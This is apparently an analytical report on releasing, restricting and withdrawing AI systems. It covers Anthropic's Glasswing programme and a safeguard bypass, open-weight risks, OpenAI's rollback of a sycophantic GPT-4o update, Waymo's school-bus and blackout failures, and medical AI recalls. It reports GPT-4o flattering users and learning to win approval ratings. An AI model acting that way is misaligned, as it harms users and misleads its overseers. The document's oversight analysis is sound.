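The partners used the time well, at least for finding flaws. Anthropic's first progress update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported on May 22 that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

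Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws. Security experts checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. The projects' maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Most of the reports were recent, and the industry usually allows 90 days for a repair, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

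Little had improved by the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger. He found 26,153 suspected flaws and only 202 marked as fixed. These totals understate the repair rate because most of the suspected flaws had not yet been checked. Maintainers had received roughly 2,500 reports, so the share fixed was about 8%, or 17% if Anthropic's separate count of 421 repairs is right. The model also seems to overstate how serious flaws are. Among findings that both had rated, it rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

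Companies can repair their own code much faster than volunteers can repair free software that thousands of companies use. Money and help with repairs were probably more useful to those volunteers than a few extra weeks. Users then have more patches to install. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft's July update covered a record 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record, set a month earlier.

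CyberScoop also reports that AI contributed little to the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026. The restriction may have prevented attacks, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. The period is too short to tell which, because it includes less than three months of Glasswing.

### How access leaked and widened

The restriction failed on the first day, if press reports are right. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group began using the model on the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's habits to guess where to find the model. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*,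 Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond a supplier's systems or affected its own.

A leak becomes hard to avoid as more people get access. If 5,000 people have access, and each has a one-in-5,000 chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. With 20,000 people, it is 98%. But a defensive programme has to grow to protect more than a few large companies.

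In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. They came from more than 15 countries, included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and had to meet security requirements before joining. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools to defend themselves.

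A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards, and gave Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a contest in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to bypass Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks nearly everything the safeguards block, though the UK institute had made progress towards one.

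On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could comply only by disconnecting every customer. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says Anthropic understood the reason to be a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It adds that the company had seen this method used to find a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

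Amazon told the White House about the bypass, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner, so the discovery may owe little to general release. The timing, however, suggests that the public found the bypass within days, after selected testers had missed it for weeks. That would not be surprising, because if one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour attacking the safeguards, they would spend 10,000 hours in total.

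Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, with the government's approval. Since October, it has granted access to its Mythos models for security work through a standing three-tier scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The original preview restricted access to buy time, but this scheme does so to limit misuse. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The highest tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users by default, and the US government helps to review each application.

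### Protection and concentrated power

The Stimson Center, an American research institute, argues that restricting access concentrates power over AI in a few companies and US agencies. It also fears that governments will work on keeping models away from attackers when they should be repairing weak systems. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Scorah and Petras (2026) object in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that workers and watchdogs were left out of the discussions.

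The order of June 12 makes the concern about power more concrete. A foreign water company that depended on Mythos 5 would have lost access overnight because of a decision in Washington, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

Limiting access to selected users also makes a company's claims harder to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier disputes that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that outsiders can later confirm it hasn't changed its account. But outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the flaw is real. An independent auditor with full access could check that without putting users at risk.

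Public criticism can improve a product quickly once outsiders can use it. When Fable 5 came out, requests flagged as possible attempts to copy its abilities went to a weaker model without the user being told. AI researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

The case for restricting access seems stronger when the restriction is short. Patching a flaw protects everyone who installs the patch, including people who never had access to the model, and even the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. The case weakens as rivals catch up, because attackers can then use other models while the restriction still limits scrutiny and competition. It would help if developers said at the start what would end the restriction, such as a comparable model going on general sale. Anthropic tied general release to better safeguards,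 and it alone decided when they were good enough.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because customers reached both models through servers. A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer switch it off for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an update in 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

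A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over who uses it. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then share the altered copy. Retraining for a harmless purpose can also weaken the safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI. If the developer later fixes a fault, only users who choose to install the fix will get it.

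An open release can therefore create enormous exposure that the developer barely sees, though other people may see more. Researchers can inspect the weights, compare the model's behaviour with the developer's claims, and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Security teams can run it on their own machines without a company's permission. Critics of Glasswing wanted much of this access.

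Casper and colleagues suggest a stage of partial access before the weights are released, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. If the developer hosts the model during this stage, it should catch many ordinary faults. It will learn much less about harmful retraining, because users of a hosted model can't freely alter the weights. The developer would have to try such retraining itself, and it might miss methods that others find later, when they have unlimited time with the weights.

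Tse and colleagues conclude that tests before an open release should flag a model at a lower level of dangerous ability than tests of a hosted model. This follows because a developer who waits too long can still publish the weights later, but cannot get them back after publishing too early.

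## Widening in steps and stepping back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers, or owns every car in its fleet, can release a new version gradually. It starts with perhaps 1% of users or a few dozen cars, chosen at random because volunteers differ from other people, and keeps the rest on the old version for comparison. It holds the release at that size for a fixed period (the *dwell time*), then compares the two groups against criteria written down beforehand (the *gate*). If the new version passes, the developer extends it to more users or cars and repeats the process. If it fails, the developer restores the old version, which is called a *rollback*. A developer can also step back by keeping the new version but narrowing its use, as Waymo did when it took its cars off the freeways.

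The comparison group is important because complaints about a chatbot may rise in exam season whichever version people use. Suppose 1% of users normally complain and a new version raises this to 1.2%. With 10,000 people in each group, the developer would expect about 100 complaints from one and 120 from the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 in each, it would expect about 1,000 and 1,200, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

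A gate, like the stopping rule in a medical trial, works only if the developer sets its criteria before seeing the results. If a developer watches 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good version has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A team keen to launch will get used to explaining alarms away, and may do the same with a real one. The criteria should therefore state which measures can stop a launch on their own, and how much each would have to change to do so.

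### What late detection costs

Suppose a software update introduces a fault that causes one dangerous event every 5 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If staff take three weeks to notice the fault, the average number of dangerous events in that time will be

(3 × 4 million) / 5 million = 2.4

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. With five times the mileage and the same three weeks, the average would be 12.

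Installing the update in only a tenth of today's cars would cut the average to 0.24. But there would be a 79% chance of no event, in which case the company would probably update the other cars without knowing about the fault. The updated cars would need to drive 15 million miles for a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once. The whole fleet covers that in less than four weeks, while a tenth of the fleet would need more than eight months.

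Gradual release works much better for common faults. If a fault causes an event every 100,000 miles, a tenth of the fleet will have about four events a week, and the whole fleet about 40. The company would almost certainly find the fault either way, but the smaller release would do a tenth of the harm.

Late detection does more harm when use is growing fast. If a product's total use doubles every week, and the developer takes three weeks to confirm a fault after the first report, total use will have grown eightfold by then, and seven-eighths of it will have come after that report. The developer can avoid this by holding each step for longer than it takes to notice and confirm a failure. No company is likely to hold an update for years, though, so effects that take years to appear will usually be missed before the next step. A small step also can't reveal a failure that depends on the size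 of the fleet, such as the stoppage during San Francisco's power cut.

Delaying an update that repairs a fault leaves the rest of the fleet exposed to that fault. If the fault causes an event every 2 million miles, keeping the update to a tenth of the fleet for three weeks will allow about five events that a full release would have prevented. An urgent repair may therefore justify a shorter dwell time than an ordinary improvement, even though the repair could introduce a fault of its own.

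### GPT-4o and the limits of a sample

In April 2025 OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed a review that included a trial on a sample of users.

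The review began with offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

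A few testers felt uneasy about an OpenAI update whose figures were good. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger sample would not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery. Ten times as many users would only have given OpenAI a more precise measure of that enjoyment. The trial was especially unsuited to catching this fault because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training, so the model had partly learned to win the kind of approval that the trial measured. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but testing changes one at a time can't reveal a fault that appears only when several are combined.

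The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because staff were trying to avoid new faults.

OpenAI responded quickly, but the release had been even faster. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had stopped the release at 5% of them over the same weekend, those 25 million people would probably have produced the same complaints, with a twentieth of the exposure.

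OpenAI afterwards changed its rules for approving launches. It had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination, in which a model invents facts, to track progress. Now either problem can block a launch, as can problems with a model's reliability or personality, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user data look good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, promised to announce even subtle updates, and planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers try the model first.

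A test for sycophancy will help if the same fault returns, but the next fault may be one that nobody measures. Giving testers more say is a better protection against that, though it could hold up good updates. OpenAI has not said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. A less disruptive response to a vague worry might be to keep the release small while people read a sample of conversations, looking for whatever the testers found odd. The alpha phase seems less promising for this kind of fault because it relies on volunteers.

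### A repair that did not hold

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known trouble at school buses. Waymo then changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, in a software release dated August 20, 2025. According to the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the software would now sometimes classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from combining parts that had each seemed harmless.

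The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, so Waymo seems to have spent several weeks extending it without finding the fault. In the first known case, on September 22, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continuing, but the company only later recognised the cause. In October its engineers noticed such cases becoming more common and identified the fault. On October 30 a safety committee decided to issue an urgent repair, which Waymo installed in stages between November 5 and 17.

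Federal investigators learned from a news report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus, then driven around it near children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week and concluded that other such incidents had probably already happened. At that rate, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the repair.

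There had been others. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the city's school district to Waymo, counted 19 violations by November 20, or about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the violations came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that the software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, in which case Waymo's assurance was premature.

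The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On November 24, Topka (2025), who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on December 2 and filed the report eight days later. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because all 3,067 of them already had the new software.

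In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after the test, and by mid-January the total had reached 24.

One of these had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on January 12. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth vehicle passed, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on with the stop arms still out. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School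 Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the investigators, who have not yet determined the probable cause.

The November repair could not have prevented this. It stopped cars from prioritizing a possible blockage over waiting for the bus, but here the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. There may be other causes too, since FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* describes recordings in which cars keep accelerating past a bus, rather than stopping and then driving on. An engineer who repairs one cause may reasonably report success while the school district still sees the same violation.

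In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. The total presumably includes many incidents missing from Austin's count, because 19 of the 25 tickets Austin had issued by March were for violations in or before November.

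Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The last known violation in Austin was on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Austin's schools have been open for about 20 weeks since then, and at the previous autumn's rate the district would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. All 519 of the district's buses have cameras, so if Waymo's statement is right, its cars have improved a great deal in Austin. The statement is much weaker evidence about districts without bus cameras, where a citation depends on someone happening to see the car.

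### Whether Waymo should have stepped back

Waymo refused to stop driving during school-bus hours. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company says it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. According to the recall report, no car had hit anyone while passing a bus, and the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians.

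A crash in January suggests how much that last defence can do. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. No school bus was involved. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Good sensors and brakes probably made the crash much less serious, but they couldn't prevent it, and school buses have stop arms because children run out from behind vehicles.

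In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful human driver in each situation, and that a good average safety record does not excuse a known fault. He says Waymo should have removed school buses from its cars' operational domain. Waymo could have avoided scheduled stops when children use them, put safety drivers back in its cars, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. The district already had an app that tracked its buses.

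He also estimates that Waymo's cars did far worse than human drivers. Austin had recorded 24 violations for about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100, compared with roughly one per 100 cars with human drivers. This comparison overstates the gap because Waymo's cars drive more. NHTSA's figures imply something like 650 to 1,000 miles a week for each car, perhaps three or four times as much as a private car. Per mile, Waymo's cars were about three or four times as likely to pass a bus illegally. This estimate is still rough because nobody has counted how many stopped buses each group met.

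Koopman thinks that people also learn faster. The better evidence for this is that violations in Austin fell from at least 10,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the district installed cameras. His own reason, that about 98% of Austin drivers who got a ticket did not get a second one that term, is weaker. If only 1% of drivers get a ticket at all, most would avoid a second even if they had learned nothing from the first.

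Koopman's criticism of Waymo's mileage is much stronger. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not have revealed a fault introduced in August. He speculates that Waymo had switched to a system that learns the whole driving task from data, which would make individual faults harder to repair.

The district's demand would also have had a safety drawback. The hours it named make up about a quarter of the week. If Austin's 200 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, spread evenly over the day, stopping them during those hours would have removed about 50,000 miles a week. If people had driven those miles instead, Waymo's published crash rates imply roughly one extra injury crash every six or seven weeks, usually a minor one. This is a reason to prefer Koopman's narrower restrictions, which would have kept cars away from places where children were boarding but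 allowed them on every other street. Waymo accepted similar restrictions for floods and freeway roadworks. Because violations continued after the first repair, it should have accepted them here too.

### Recalls of medical AI

In the United States, a medical device recall can mean correcting the device as well as removing it, so a software recall is often an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled at least once. Some had several recalls, and the researchers counted a recall once for each device it affected, which gave a total of 182. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these.

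Seventy-nine recalls, or 43%, came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The study's survival estimates imply that 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two after that. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.7. For example, if 3% of validated devices had a recall, about 8% of the others would. The study adjusted for a device's specialty, its year of clearance and the type of company that made it. Company type had an even stronger association with recalls, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead such companies to launch too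 soon. Large companies may also sell more units and have more people looking for faults, which would lead to more recalls even if their devices were equally good.

A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate over time, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Together, the two studies make it likely, though far from certain, that untested devices cause more problems after clearance.

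Half of the recalls in the second study came more than 458 days after authorisation. A one-year monitored introduction would therefore have ended before most of them, although closer monitoring would presumably have found some of the faults sooner.

### Noticing harm after clearance

A device that has never been recalled may still be making serious mistakes. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people a month and ten of them have cancer. If a software update raises the device's miss rate from one cancer in ten to two in ten, the hospital will average two misses a month instead of one. Nobody could distinguish that from chance in a single month, and the hospital may not learn of a missed cancer until a year later. A hundred such hospitals pooling their data would find about 200 misses a month instead of 100, an unmistakable difference once the diagnoses come in.

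American monitoring of medical devices depends heavily on individual reports of harm. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed may never blame the software. The reports also don't include how many patients the device handled safely, so regulators can't calculate a rate of harm from them, just as they can't calculate a crash rate when robotaxi companies report crashes without mileage.

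The reports do provide some information. In the 2026 study, devices flagged by one tool for tracking safety reports had about four times the recall rate of others, though the true ratio could be anywhere from almost 1 to 13. The estimated rate was also higher for devices that people had used incorrectly, which suggests that regulators should monitor how staff use a device as well as its accuracy.

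*Early Recalls* proposes requiring tests on patients before clearance, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies evidence that the device works. With an expiring clearance, a company would have to collect data after release to stay on the market, whereas today it can keep selling a device as long as nobody proves that something is wrong. Regulators would have to set the expiry period carefully, because hospitals would lose a useful device if its maker were slow to finish a study.

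### Who can withdraw a system, and how fast

| System | From | To | Time | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Everyone has the update | OpenAI restores the old version | About 4 days | OpenAI |
| Waymo's school-bus fault | First known case | Every car has the repair | 8 weeks | Waymo, during a federal investigation |
| Recalled AI medical devices | FDA authorisation | Recall | Median of 15 months | Usually the manufacturer |

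The medical figure includes time before anything went wrong, so it exaggerates how slowly medicine responds. Still, a hospital device is harder to withdraw than a chatbot. OpenAI and Waymo can change every copy themselves, while a medical company often has to persuade each hospital to install a new version. Many hospitals were still using Epic's first sepsis model three years after the second came out.

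Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to decide to issue a repair and only 12 days to install it, so technology was not the main reason the process took eight weeks. A rollback might have been quicker, because the software from before August had not shown this fault. But it would have removed any safety improvements in the newer release, so Waymo would have had to judge which version was worse overall.

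The people at risk often have little say in these decisions. Austin's school district could ticket Waymo and ask it to stop. Twenty-five tickets at $300 each come to $7,500. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo paid every ticket on time, which a district police official took as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing. Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo to stop offering rides when children were arriving or leaving, according to Education Week (2026). A hospital has more say because it can stop using a device without waiting for the manufacturer or the FDA.

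Public bodies have more power over cars than over chatbots, but they use it unevenly. NHTSA can demand a recall, and California could ban Waymo from its freeways because the state issues the company's permits. The NTSB can only make recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's final report to take one to two years and notes that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to many of the NTSB's earlier recommendations on automated driving.

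Koopman suggests that states give robotaxi companies penalty points, as they do human drivers, and make a company stop or restrict its cars once it has too many points. This would take the decision away from the company that loses money by stopping. A fleet of 20,000 cars will collect more points than a fleet of 200 even if each car drives better, so the limit would need to account for fleet size. A limit per million miles would do that, but a company whose cars have a fault near schools could stay under it by driving many miles on quiet roads at night. For school buses, the fairest measure would be violations per stopped bus, which a regulator could calculate only if companies had to report how many stopped buses their cars encountered.

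## What appears only when everyone uses it

A careful release can miss both common-cause failures and slow effects, but for different reasons. A long enough test with a dozen doctors can reveal a slow effect such as lost skill. But a dozen cars could drive for ten years without ever bringing a city's traffic to a halt, because there are too few of them.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes, though, a car waits at the junction until a remote worker confirms it can go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked well during smaller outages.

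Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed down, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

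The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts have mistaken this for the number of stranded cars, but Waymo had just over half that many cars in the area. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had ordinary causes such as congestion.

Even so, a few of the stops did a lot of harm. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move another out of the way, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold, on a day when they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than average. A common-cause failure is especially harmful when the event that disables the system also occupies everyone who could help,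 as it did here.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo's later account supports this. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, so a test of one car at one dark junction would have looked reassuring.

### How the queue grows

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). How often the cars need help is not public. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed this figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

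An example with invented rates shows how a queue can form. Suppose 1,000 cars are in a blackout and each drives for five minutes between requests. Seventy workers answer the requests, spending 30 seconds on each.

Requests: 1,000 / 5 = 200 a minute

Answers: 70 × 2 = 140 a minute

At first the backlog grows by 60 requests a minute. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the growth slows, and it stops once 700 cars are driving and 300 are waiting, because 700 cars make exactly 140 requests a minute. Each stop then lasts 300/140, or a little over two, minutes.

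| Cars in the blackout | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 | 300 | 2 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,300 | 9 minutes |
| 4,000 | 3,300 | 24 minutes |

With 500 cars, the workers keep up. They run out of spare time at about 770 cars, and after that each additional car leaves one more car standing still. A company would see little warning of this while its fleet grew to 500.

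The example probably exaggerates demand, because Waymo's 7,000 crossings, spread over an afternoon, come to about 20 a minute. The real queue may have formed because answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or because most of the workers were busy with other cities.

The example leaves out how stopped cars block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that some robotaxis were stuck behind other robotaxis (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that is boxed in while the car in front of it is still waiting. Smith suspects that many companies manage such queues badly, which would make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

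Reducing requests works as well as hiring. If the cars in the example drove for ten minutes between requests, 1,000 of them would make only 100 requests a minute and the queue would disappear. Waymo has taken this approach by letting staff mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Staff also now get an alert when requests surge.

The drawback is that the cars will make more decisions without a person checking them. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings led to a crash, the crash rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as one in 2,300 crossings. The cars also presumably asked for help at the harder junctions, so the record of unaided crossings provides the least evidence about those. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman warns against pressure to minimise requests for help and says companies need a way to add remote staff quickly in an emergency.

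Fleet size is only part of the cause. A company with 100 cars and seven workers would have the same staff-to-car ratio, and 30 of its cars would be stopped at any moment. They might go almost unnoticed if scattered across a city, though the company could have learned from them.

### The Fourth of July

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, though nobody reported an injury (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reports that the trouble started more than two hours before the show. The cars with flat batteries added to the traffic, which kept tow trucks from reaching them.

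Waymo had prepared for the evening by placing an employee in the city's emergency centre, agreeing to limit where people could order a car, and having a team ready to move cars by hand. But the mayor later cited reports that the manual overrides meant for police and firefighters had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The city's transport agency also apologised for its own failures that night, so Waymo was not the only cause of the gridlock.

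The repairs Waymo made after the blackout did little to help here because the traffic lights were working. Fixing one cause of fleet-wide failure does not remove others, such as crowds and flat batteries.

Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 by August 2026. The company says unusual incidents are becoming less frequent as it expands, which may be true. But even if the rate per car had halved over this period, the total number of incidents that cities' emergency services have to deal with would have nearly tripled.

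### When keeping the cars away stops working

For Fleet Week in October, San Francisco kept Waymo and Zoox out of a large area around the waterfront, citing lessons from July 4 (KQED, *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, the company agreed to pause service before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

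Pausing robotaxi service protects the streets as long as people have other ways to travel. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that pausing can't be a permanent answer, because a janitor has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician has to get to the hospital. At present, most such workers can take a bus or call a human driver. If robotaxis eventually replace much of that service, withdrawing them during a storm will become an emergency. A small pilot can't show how bad this would be, because hardly anyone depends on it.

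### Doctors who lose practice

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out polyps during colonoscopies. They compared only procedures done without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

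The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so the detection rate may have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. With about 1,400 colonoscopies, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from under two percentage points to more than ten. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as a signal that needs testing. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when working without the software, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

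A more careful study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
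|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The software also gave the experienced doctors no measurable benefit, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely but does not rule it out.

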